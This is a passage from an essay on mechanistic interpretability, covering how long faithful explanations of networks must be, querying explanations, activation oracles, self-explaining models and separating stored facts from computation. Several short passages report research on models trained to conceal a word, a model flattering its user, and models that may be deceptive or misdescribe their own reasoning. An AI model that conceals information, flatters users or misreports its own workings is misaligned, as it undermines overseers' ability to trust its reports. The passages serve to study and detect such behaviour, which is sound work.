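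ARC has also done very little concrete work on real data so far. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. One of these goals is to separate what a model has learned about the world from how it computes. He thinks everything a network computes very likely has an explanation, but he sees less than a 50% chance that finding the explanation is about as easy as training the network.

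If the method works, the explanation of a network that stores many facts doesn't need to repeat them. The algorithm that uses the explanation also receives the weights, so the explanation can describe where facts such as birthdays are stored, and the algorithm can read them from the weights.

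## Letting the explanation query the model

An explanation could run the network, or part of it, as one of its steps, instead of reading facts from the weights as ARC's algorithm would. In each run, or query, the explanation specifies an input and the network returns an output. A querying explanation contains a way to get the birthdays rather than the birthdays themselves, and nobody has to extract the stored facts in advance. The impossibility theorems don't rule it out, because it has access to the network.

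### One query per birthday

Suppose researchers have found that the birthday network works in three stages. The first layers turn the letters of a name into an address, which is a list of numbers. The middle layers turn the address into a number between 0 and 32,767 that stands for a day, and the last layers turn that number into a date. A querying explanation could then consist of three instructions:

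1. Calculate the address from the letters of the name, using a formula that comes with the explanation.
2. Run the network's middle layers on this address and write down the day number they return.
3. Count that many days forward from the earliest date the network can output, allowing for leap years.

If the formula and the calendar rules fit into 4 kilobytes, the explanation is about 32,000 bits long. Recovering every date takes a million queries, one per name, and each query returns 15 bits.

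The dates still have to come from somewhere. Suppose we keep a list of the network's answers in the order in which they arrive. Anyone with the explanation and this list can recover all the dates without the network, by reading the next answer from the list whenever the explanation calls for a query. Together they form a standalone explanation, so the length bound applies to their sum:

length of the explanation + bits received from the network ≥ about 15 million bits.

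A reader with an explanation of 32,000 bits therefore needs at least 998,000 queries of this kind to recover the whole table. But someone who wants to know how the network finds a date may need only a few.

### "Run the network"

An explanation that queries the network can be much shorter: "Give the network the name and report its answer." At 8 bits per character, it takes 384 bits.

| Explanation | Length | Queries for a million names | Bits received |
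|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 15 million bits | 0 | 0 |
| Three instructions | about 32,000 bits | 1 million | 15 million |
| "Give the network the name and report its answer" | 384 bits | 1 million | 15 million |

The one-line version is perfectly faithful but gives no information about how the network works. It would apply equally well to GPT-4 with one word changed. If we judge explanations that query the model only by length and faithfulness, this one will always rank first.

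Gross ran into this problem when looking for a way to grade explanations. In the interview with Filan, he discusses causal scrubbing, a test in which researchers randomise the activity of every part of a network that an explanation calls irrelevant. If the network still behaves as before, the explanation passes. The whole network passes easily as an explanation of itself, because there is nothing left to randomise. Counting an explanation's nodes, meaning its separate steps, doesn't solve this, because Gross also wanted to let an explanation divide up the computation differently from the network's layers. It could then have a single node that runs the whole network.

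Filan suggested compressing the description of what each node does and counting the bits. The single node would then need a very long description, because it would include the network's weights. This works only because the count includes everything the network has stored, which a querying explanation is supposed to avoid. We could leave the middle layers of the birthday network out of the count because we only query them, but the same reasoning would let us leave out all the layers.

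### Restricting the queries

Forbidding queries to the whole network and allowing them only to parts of it would not be enough. An explanation could still run the first half of the layers and pass the result to the second half, which is no more informative than running them all at once. The rule would also have to cover what passes between the parts. In the three instructions, the address comes from a formula and the day number goes into a calculation about the calendar, so a reader can follow both without the network. When the layers are split in half, the reader copies thousands of numbers from one half to the other without knowing what any of them mean.

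Limiting the number of queries doesn't separate the two explanations of the birthday network, because the one-line explanation and the three instructions both need one query per name. If we allowed only 500,000 queries for the whole table, either explanation would have to contain the other half of the dates, about 7.5 million bits. The limit is more useful when some answers follow from others. If people can also ask the network for star signs, running it for every date and every sign takes 2 million queries, while an explanation that includes the rule for star signs needs only 1 million. The limit therefore favors explanations that state rules, but not explanations that describe how the network retrieves facts that follow no rule.

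A better restriction is to require the explanation to predict what happens when researchers interfere with the network, as in the earlier test of swapping one person's position for another's. If they put in Boris's address while the network is processing "Anna", the three instructions correctly predict Boris's birthday, using a query to the unaltered network to get the date, while the one-line explanation wrongly gives Anna's. The explanation must not be allowed to query the altered network, because it could then just run the network and report the result again. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly scores descriptions of single features by looking at the effects of intervening on the feature.

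Researchers can test only a sample of the possible interventions because there are so many. An explanation may correctly predict the effect of swapping addresses but fail when someone changes a single number within an address. Still, requiring an explanation to predict the effects of interventions is the only one of these restrictions that directly tests whether it describes the steps the network takes.

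We could also require an independent check of each answer, for example against a register of births. This requirement wouldn't exclude the one-line explanation, because the birthday network is always right. For a network that makes mistakes, the register would be the wrong standard, since an explanation should reproduce those mistakes. Independent checks become important when we ask a model to describe how it works, because its description can be false, whereas running the model shows what it outputs.

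### Borrowing another model's knowledge

An explanation can also get its facts from a different model. "The network outputs the person's date of birth" would be enough to recover every answer if the reader had a helper model that knew everyone's birthday. But suppose we train another network on a list with an error, and it gives 3 May 1961 for a man born on 4 May. Querying that network returns 3 May, while the helper wrongly predicts that it will answer 4 May. Relying on a helper works only where the two models agree, and we often want an explanation because a network has done something unexpected.

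The best-known early example of borrowed knowledge is OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023), which used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to explain the neurons of GPT-2. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), GPT-4 received pieces of text with one neuron's response to each word or word fragment, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then simulated how a neuron fitting that explanation would respond, and the score depended on how well these responses matched the real ones, according to the news site The Decoder.

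One of the explanations was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". It is short because GPT-4 already encodes which names belong to films and which characters appear in them. A program without that information would need a long list to make the same predictions. The phrase is therefore a description of the neuron's responses conditional on having GPT-4.

Even with GPT-4's knowledge, most of the explanations were poor. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. More capable explainer models got higher average scores, but GPT-4 still did worse than people, and the method worked less well on larger networks.

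An explanation can also score highly without revealing much about what a neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences. The method would describe both the same way. Because the explanations only describe a correlation, they may fail on unusual text. Gross called this cool work but wondered how far anyone could trust the labels. This doubt was one of his reasons for wanting to grade explanations by proofs, which are harder to cheat.

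### Models trained to explain themselves

If an explanation that borrows another model's knowledge fails where the two models differ, the best model to borrow from might be a copy of the one we want to explain. To test this, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran experiments on a target model, then trained explainer models to predict the results. Some explainers started as copies of the target and others as different models. The target stayed fixed, so a model that "explains itself" here is a retrained copy explaining the original.

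In one task, the target completes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace some of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer predicts whether the answer will change and, if so, to what. In another, the target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer predicts how the answer would change without the hint. The target in both tasks was Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights.

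| Explainer | Replaced activity: fully correct | Removed hint: fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

A third task was to describe what individual features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to. The trained copy of that model did slightly better than a related model with 70 billion weights, even after the researchers had helped the larger model read the smaller one's activity. The gap was wider for ordinary activity than for single features, with the copy scoring 49.7 out of 100 and the larger model 33.8 on an automatic measure much like OpenAI's. Similarity to the model being explained therefore seems to help more than general ability.

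These explainers nearly meet the restriction on interventions, because they predict the result without running the altered network. But when activity is replaced, their predictions are wrong more than a third of the time. An explainer may also correctly predict that "France" will change to "Italy" without explaining the steps in between. Its prediction depends on 8 billion weights of its own, which are as hard to understand as the target's. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

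The untrained model's result suggests that a chatbot can be wrong about why it gave an answer, even when it has no apparent reason to deceive anyone. The researchers chose the questions so that the hint changed the answer in about half the cases, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6%.

### Asking about a model's activity

Another approach is to train a model to answer questions about activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the network to accept activations as input alongside a question in ordinary language. Across about a million training examples, the copy had to answer questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, give yes-or-no judgements about a text, and guess the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

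The next test used networks that had learned to conceal information. One group gave hints about a word without ever using it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on a network's internals.

Another of their tests closely resembles the birthday network. They invented 100 people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food and a country of origin, and trained language models on biographies of them. The models answered open-ended questions about these people correctly more than 80% of the time. The oracle saw only the activations a model produced while reading "My name is" and the name. It was right about 14% of the time for models with public weights and 35% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

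Querying the network, then, is a much better way to look up a stored fact than asking an oracle about its activations, possibly because a network need not retrieve someone's favourite food until a question calls for it. But queries to the network also have to be worded carefully. When Karvonen and colleagues turned the same questions into yes-or-no questions, the models that had learned the biographies did little better than chance. An explanation that relies on querying such a model would have to specify how to word the questions.

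An oracle's correct answer may not come directly from the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes two other possibilities. The oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer as anyone who read that text would, or it may answer from its own knowledge, as it mostly did when researchers used it to study topics that Chinese models censor. In three tasks where reconstructing the text couldn't help, the oracles performed at or near chance. When they had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem, they gave the same few numbers whatever the problem.

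The paper recommends asking the oracle the same question with no activations. If the oracle still answers correctly, its correct answer is not evidence that it read anything from the network. This is an easy way to check whether the oracle could be answering from its own knowledge, and it would make sense for any explanation that relies on a helper model.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think that some of the poor results came from how researchers had scored the answers. The oracles tended to answer "No" to everything. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle was right half the time, no better than chance. But when a case with flattery was compared with a case without, the oracle leaned further towards "Yes" on the case with flattery 83% of the time, so it had picked up some information about flattery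 that its answers didn't show.

Bauer and colleagues also improved the training, mainly by writing better practice questions, but the new oracles still often give made-up answers. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. In the Taboo game, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but kept an answer in only 19.4% of cases.

An oracle may make the same mistake every time, so ten matching replies from one oracle don't independently confirm an answer. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that failed to name a particular concept after fine-tuning. A standard oracle could still recover the concept, and so could a simple statistical test on the failing oracle's own activity. The failing oracles were usually confident, so repeating the question might well have produced the same wrong answer.

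### Descriptions that can rebuild the activity

Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for known answers by training two models together. The first describes an activation in under 500 words or word fragments, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both are rewarded for an accurate reconstruction, and by the end of training they recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

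Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker long before it started to reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples had paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the data.

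Researchers could also use the descriptions to change what the model did. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description and changed related words too. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended its next line with "mouse" or "house".

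But the descriptions contain many false claims, including quotations from text that was not in the model's input. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that in Anthropic's experiments, 64% of the claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of the claims about details were.

The same article shows that an accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that the description is true. Before the joint training, both models practise on descriptions that Claude wrote. The researchers repeated the procedure on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, but told Claude to make every statement false. After training, 99.3% of the claims in the new descriptions were implausible, yet the second model recovered 68% of the variation, compared with 70% in the normal version. The descriptions still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, which may have supplied much of the information.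 The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the second model learned to use.

A description can meet the definition of a faithful explanation to within a stated error and still be false when a person reads it as English, because the second model interprets it differently than the person does. In the terms of *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, the second model is a decoder, which can contain much of the explanation's meaning.

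Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the second model could help separate true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the test is unreliable for any single claim. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true. These results cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check against the original, and that check isn't available for claims about what the model believes.

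### Checking what a model tells us

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the fixed explanation with a conversation. The model would infer what the user knows and is confused about, and teach the user about itself over many turns. For example, a chess program that talks could work out which ideas a player already understands, then set puzzles that lead up to an idea no human has thought of. This resembles Greenblatt's idea of a manual written only on request.

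The proposal hasn't been tested in experiments yet, and its examples are imaginary. Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation may miss important behaviour and that the method depends on a cooperative model. For models that might be deceptive, they suggest talking to the model while researchers alter its internal activity, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. The model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers can see. But a contradiction wouldn't prove deception. Judging by the untrained model that overlooked the effect of hints, an honest model might also contradict the evidence because it can't accurately describe how it works.

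Some claims are easier to check than to derive, even if the source is untrustworthy. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a powerful prover, using random questions that will very probably expose a false claim. A simple check of this type works for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation. Suppose a helper claims that multiplying two tables of whole numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. Each table has 10,000 rows and columns, so multiplying A and B the ordinary way takes a trillion steps.

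1. Choose a random list r of 10,000 zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r and compare the two answers.

The answers always match if C is right, and differ at least half the time if C is wrong anywhere. Each round takes about 300 million steps, so twenty rounds take about 6 billion, less than 1% of the work of the full multiplication. The chance that a wrong C would pass all twenty is less than one in a million.

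A check like this could confirm that a helper has correctly run part of a network too large for us to run. But the claim being checked must be exact, such as the day number that the middle layers return for a given address. "The model takes the user for a Russian speaker" isn't exact enough, because nobody has specified which calculation would make it false, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to look for other evidence. They replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the user's message, and the model still replied in Russian.

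## Whether stored knowledge can be separated from the machinery that uses it

A relative explanation of the birthday network takes the dates as given, and a querying explanation runs the middle layers to get them. Both need a boundary inside the network between the stored facts and the steps that use them. The birthday network has this boundary because we invented it that way. Training only reduces the loss, so there is no particular reason it would create one.

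Without a boundary between stored knowledge and the machinery that uses it, a list of the dates a network has stored would be of little help, because the network might handle every name by its own route through the weights. We would also have to query the whole network rather than one part of it.

### How a model recalls an athlete's sport

In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. An athlete's name gives little clue to their sport, so the model must have memorised most of the answers.

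The team could trace the route in outline:

1. The first two attention layers bring the parts of the name together at its last word.
2. Five further layers turn the combined name into a list of numbers, from which a simple weighted sum can pick out the sport.
3. Attention heads later in the model copy the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model needs it.

With nearly everything else in the early part of the model switched off, the five layers still gave the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set.

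The team couldn't work out how the five layers do this. One hypothesis was that the first few layers turn each name into an arbitrary code and the rest hold the sport for each code, much as a birthday network computes a position from the letters of a name. The sport should then be impossible to predict from the activity in the early layers. But when the team trained simple classifiers on the activity after each layer, the classifiers' accuracy on new names rose steadily through the layers that should only have been computing codes. The model evidently starts retrieving the sport before it has finished locating the stored entry.

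After six or seven person-months of work, the team largely gave up. They suspected there was nothing more to find. A network that adds numbers by a general method has meaningful intermediate results, such as carried digits, but a memorised list needn't have any. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone remember that George Brett plays baseball. The team had also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of whole numbers, and these were no easier to understand.

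They recommended treating the five layers as a lookup table that takes a name and returns a sport, and studying what later layers do with the result. This gives us a usable boundary even though we don't know how the table works inside. An explanation that queries the network could call these layers as one of its steps.

The table probably contains a lot more than sports. The five layers have about 50,000 neurons, but the sports of 1,500 athletes amount to at most 2,400 bits. Unless we understand the layers, it is hard to be sure we have found everything they add.

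The network also retrieves facts less neatly than a database does. The later attention heads retrieve an athlete's sport even when the prompt asks about something else. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and found that models add up the contributions of several independent mechanisms. For instance, one mechanism might boost anything connected with the Colosseum and another might boost countries in general, so "Italy" is the only answer that both boost. An explanation can include this addition as a step, but no single part of the network returns the answer.

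### One fact in several places

A database normally keeps one entry for each fact, and every question about the fact leads to that entry. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether language models work this way. They used five kinds of fact, such as the capitals of countries and the instruments that musicians play, and asked for each fact in several formats, including open questions, multiple choice, and true-or-false statements.

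The first test covered 105 saved stages in the training of a model with 7 billion weights. If every format drew on the same store, a model that could retrieve a fact in one format should also retrieve it in any other format it could handle. The model failed to do so in 47.9% of 1,031 cases, and a model with 32 billion weights failed about as often. Weak skill with a format may explain some of these failures, because a model had to retrieve only a quarter of the facts in a format to count as able to handle it.

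Elhelo and colleagues then searched four other models for small groups of neurons and attention heads that matter for one fact in one format. In a 7-billion-weight model, switching off a group for countries' official languages reduced accuracy on that fact and format by 29 to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. When the researchers hid the country's name from the model and restored only the group's activity, the model recovered 69 to 102% of the lost accuracy.

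These results are evidence against a single store, but the search was biased towards finding separate ones. It favored groups of neurons that mattered for only one format, so it would have missed neurons that all the formats share. The groups may therefore contain separate links to one shared copy of the fact instead of separate copies. Elhelo and colleagues also found that models could recover much of the lost accuracy by reasoning in steps before answering, apparently with help from parts that belong to other formats.

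Even if a network keeps several copies of each fact, a relative explanation can take the fact as given, but it must also describe where each copy is and which questions lead to it. This makes the explanation longer unless a general rule covers all the facts. A querying explanation has to specify the format of its questions, because questions in different formats may draw on different copies and get different answers. This may be why the models that had learned the favourite foods of invented people did so badly on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

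Editing a fact doesn't reliably show where it is stored either. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, an overview of this research, describes experiments in which people changed a fact by editing weights far from where tracing had located it. The edit may add a new fact that overrides the old one.

### Removing what few inputs use

We could try to remove all the memorised material at once, rather than look for individual facts, and see what still works. Merullo, Vatsavaya, Bushnaq et al. (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* with OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data are public.

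The method uses the curvature of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss rises when we move the weights a little in some direction. If a model has memorised a passage, a small move in the wrong direction can ruin its recall of that passage while hardly affecting other text. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they look nearly flat when curvature is averaged over a lot of text. Directions that many inputs use stay curved in the average, so removing the flattest directions should remove memorised material and leave the shared machinery intact.

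Separating stored knowledge from the machinery that uses it should work very well in the birthday network. Changing the weights that hold one person's date affects only one of the million names, while damaging the search for the right entry affects all of them.

Merullo and colleagues estimated the curvature from about 20 million words and word fragments, then removed the flatter directions from some of the weights in three of the model's 32 layers. The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised passages that the model could continue exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, which the researchers hadn't used to tune the method, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8.

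| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106% |
| Answering factual questions with the source text supplied | 93 to 99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74 to 86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66 to 74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3 to 16% |

The first three rows are what we would expect if machinery and facts were at least partly separate. The edited model could still find answers in a text, but it could no longer recall some facts. Arithmetic doesn't fit this pattern, because it got even worse than factual recall did. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model may have memorised sums, or that it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use.

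The effect also varied by kind of fact. Accuracy on common kinds, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. The method therefore seems to separate what a model uses often from what it uses rarely. For obscure facts, this is close to separating knowledge from machinery, but the method leaves very well-known facts in the machinery and may remove rarely used skills along with the facts.

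The clearest support for separation comes from an image classifier that the researchers trained with random labels on 10% of the pictures, which it could learn only by memorising them. After a similar edit, the classifier gave the random label for 3.5% of these pictures, down from 81.6%, and the correct label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Evidently, the classifier had learned to recognise many of the mislabelled objects, but the memorised labels had been overriding that ability. However, random labels are the easiest case, because they are unrelated to the rest of the task.

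Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased anything for good, and they expect that some memorised text could return with further training.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition, the method behind the pronoun and bracket studies described earlier, doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand which parts of a network store facts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. They expect a single piece of the weights to hold the fact. Removing that piece should change the network's answers only when they depend on the fact.

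The training program tries to split the network into pieces that are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for each input. For every input, it estimates how much each piece contributes to the output, runs the network with only the most important pieces, and adjusts them so that the output more closely matches the original network's.

Parameter decomposition aims to minimise the length of the description for each input. If the birthday network split perfectly, one piece might find entries and a million others might each hold one date. Describing what happens with Anna's name would then take only two pieces. But the full collection would still contain all million dates, which take the same 15 million bits. Parameter decomposition could show us which pieces to take as given, but it can't shorten them.

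Braun and colleagues tested the method on tiny networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network passed 40 inputs through 10 internal numbers, so the inputs had to share them. The method found a piece of the weights for each input that pointed in almost exactly the right direction, though the pieces were about 6% too small. Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and the method again found a piece for each function. It also worked when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers, but more of the pieces then mixed two functions. So a mechanism can be a separate piece of the weights even if it shares all its neurons with other mechanisms.

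This version was impractical for large networks because every piece was as big as the whole network. Splitting the birthday network into a million pieces would require 100 trillion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced much smaller pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in the numbers entering a layer and adds one pattern to the numbers leaving it. Bushnaq and colleagues used these smaller pieces to split up their language model with 67 million weights.

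The split left 9,972 pieces in use, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each position in a text. I calculate that specifying which 205 takes about 1,400 bits. The pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the weights that the researchers split up. The description of the computation at one position is therefore short, but it refers to a collection about as large as those weights.

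It is unclear whether any of these pieces correspond to single facts. Choosing a pronoun and closing a bracket don't require obscure knowledge, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't split up the tables that represent individual words, where a small model may keep much of what it knows. If each of the other weights stored the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the pieces would average more than 5,000 bits each. The model may store much less, but a piece would probably still have to hold many facts, or parts of many.

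Larger models pose further problems. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the method to one set of weights in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. They showed a language model five texts, four on which one piece of the weights was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time, no better than guessing. It succeeded 62% of the time with pieces from their own method, which ties each piece to a pattern in the network's activity.

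Cao and colleagues also found pieces that match known steps in how GPT-2 chooses between "John" and "Mary", including one that detects a repeated name. Bushnaq and colleagues guard against lookup tables by requiring the output to survive the removal of any combination of unneeded pieces. Cao and colleagues didn't use this requirement because it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Their method has so far split only one set of weights at a time in models of this size, so it can't yet separate knowledge from machinery across a whole network.

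### When a fact is also a step

Some of what a network knows may be both stored knowledge and part of the machinery that uses it. People who multiply 27 by 48 on paper recall that 7 times 8 is 56, which is both a fact they memorized and a step in their calculation. Concepts have the same double role. Someone who knows what a balloon is expects a pin to burst it, and a language model could use the same association to predict the next sentence of a story. It would be hard to separate knowing about balloons from reasoning about them.

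A reader of the athlete study suggested that networks might also remember some facts through other facts, as people do with mnemonics. In a common computer code, for example, "VA==" stands for the letter T. Someone could learn this by noticing that VA and T spell VAT, the abbreviation for value-added tax, and would then recall the letter through a fact about taxes. If networks do this often, looking up a fact is itself a small computation that depends on other facts.

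Skills as well as facts can be removed from a network without damaging the rest, so removability doesn't show that knowledge is stored separately from the machinery that uses it. In *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, changing a single number destroyed a 67-million-weight model's ability to predict German text. German consists partly of vocabulary, which is arbitrary, and partly of grammar, which applies to new sentences. The change removed German as a subject, along with whatever facts and skills belonged to it.

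I think these examples show that the boundary is a matter of degree, but they don't show that it is useless. We could order everything in a network by how many inputs depend on it, with grammar near one end and birthdays near the other, and take as given everything beyond some point. The choice of point affects the explanation's length, so a relative explanation should state what it takes as given. ARC has to make a similar choice about which empirical regularities to accept.

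The length of the explanation then depends on how many of the network's bits lie between stored facts and the machinery that uses them. If nearly all of a large model's knowledge consists of obscure facts that few inputs use, we can leave nearly all of it out of the explanation, and only the rest is open to dispute. If most of it consists of associations like those about balloons, which are used in all kinds of reasoning, a relative explanation may be almost as long as a complete one. The sharp fall in recall of company executives suggests that obscure facts are fairly easy to separate, but nobody has measured how much of a network lies in between.

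### Networks that look facts up

Developers can also separate knowledge from the machinery that uses it from the start. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained language models to get specific facts from a database instead of memorising them. Their example sentence says when and where Napoleon was born and who his mother was. A model should learn that people have mothers and birthplaces, because this helps with many other sentences. The date, the place and the name "Letizia Bonaparte" can go into the database.

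1. A language model goes through the training text, about 3 billion words and word fragments from Wikipedia, and marks the specific facts. This produced a database of 54.6 million entries, each with a subject, a relation and a value.
2. The training text then contains a database request before each of these facts. The training program teaches the new model to write the request but doesn't penalise it for failing to predict the answer, so the model has little reason to memorise it.
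3. When the finished model writes a request, a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value into the text. The model continues from there.

The researchers compared the resulting model with Meta's much larger Llama 2 and with a model of the same design that they had trained on the same text without a database. One test had each model write biographies and measured how many of their statements a reference source supported. Another had each model complete a factual statement within five words.

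| Model | Weights | Biographies | Statements completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the database | 382 million | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Without the database | 382 million | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0% | 60.5% |

With the database, a network about one eighteenth the size of Llama 2 did nearly as well on both tests. Zhao and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they trained their network only on Wikipedia, while Llama 2 was trained on much broader text. When only the first predicted word counted, the database made practically no difference, and Llama 2 was well ahead. On five standard tests of language understanding, the model with the database did as well as its counterpart without one. Deleting a fact's entry from the database immediately removed that fact from the model's knowledge without harming its general abilities.

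*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach beyond Wikipedia. Its model has 360 million weights and can use an index of up to 2.2 billion pieces of text. It predicts text better than a model of the same size trained on 40 times as much data. On a test of short factual questions, it matches OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and beats Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which presumably had to answer from memory.

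These are the strongest results in favour of separation. They show that a fairly small network can use language well while most of the specific facts it needs are stored elsewhere. They also provide what both kinds of explanation require, because the database is a list of facts that people can read and each request is a query at a known point.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a fact. Zhao and colleagues and Feldman and colleagues left most of that decision to language models that had learned from a small set of marked examples. Feldman and colleagues ran the older method and their own on the same Wikipedia text and got about 145 million and 240 million entries, respectively. The models still work wherever the line is drawn within this range, which supports the view that where to draw it is partly a matter of choice.

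The newer model performs better but is also harder to explain. The older model queries the index in words, such as Napoleon's name and "birth date". The newer one's query is a list of numbers from its last layer, which can carry more of the context but which people can't read. They can still read what the index returns.

Other designs keep the facts in a separate part of the network, in a form people can't read. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), a model with 160 million weights fetches about 18 million more, selected according to the text, from a memory bank of 4.6 billion. Adding the bank to a finished model raised its average score on tests of specific knowledge by 5.1 points. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) adds a table of learned entries for short word sequences, the kind of material that Bushnaq guessed takes up much of GPT-4. An explanation could include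 looking something up in such a memory as one of its steps, but we would have to work out what the memory contains before we could take its contents as given.

*HRM-Text* (2026) offers a hint about how small a network could be if it only had to reason, without storing knowledge. Its compact model did well on mathematics tests after training on only 40 billion words and word fragments of unique text, a small fraction of what large models are trained on. This suggests that reasoning may need much less memorised material than we might assume from today's models. But the model also had some success on tests of general knowledge, so it isn't an example of reasoning without facts.

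Zhao and colleagues had to change the training to get a boundary between stored knowledge and the machinery that uses it, so none of this shows that an ordinary network has one. A model trained in the usual way can mix the two together. Developers who want explainable models might accept the change in training, especially if it also makes the models smaller. Some may prefer to add facts in a form they understand from the start. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) do this in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* by constructing layers that store a chosen set of facts without retraining.

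Keeping knowledge and reasoning too far apart may also make the knowledge harder to improve. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) argues that when developers build a database before the model learns to reason with it, the model's mistakes can't lead to improvements in the database. It proposes training the two together. People could still read and edit the database, but which facts it contains, and in what form, would depend on how the model reasons.

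## How much of the network an explanation must cover

An explanation of a language model can leave out individual facts, such as birthdays and founding dates, and still have all of the model's mechanisms to describe. Researchers disagree about how much of those mechanisms it must cover. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) is a written debate on the question.

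Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, wanted a very high standard. Greenblatt thought an explanation should recover about 99% of a large model's performance. He roughly estimated, and meant to double-check, that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance predicts text no better than GPT-3.5, the model before it. An explanation that recovers 90% may therefore cover only what weaker models can already do, and those abilities don't worry him. Shlegeris thought the standard might be "many nines of reliability".

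Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thought an explanation could be useful if it covered an important part of what a model does, or just the gist. He expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways, and would be astonished if anyone explained 99% of a model. He argued that much of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that matters for safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets something right and GPT-3.5 gets it wrong, and he doubted that GPT-4 is slightly better at everything. If so, an explanation could concentrate on those places.

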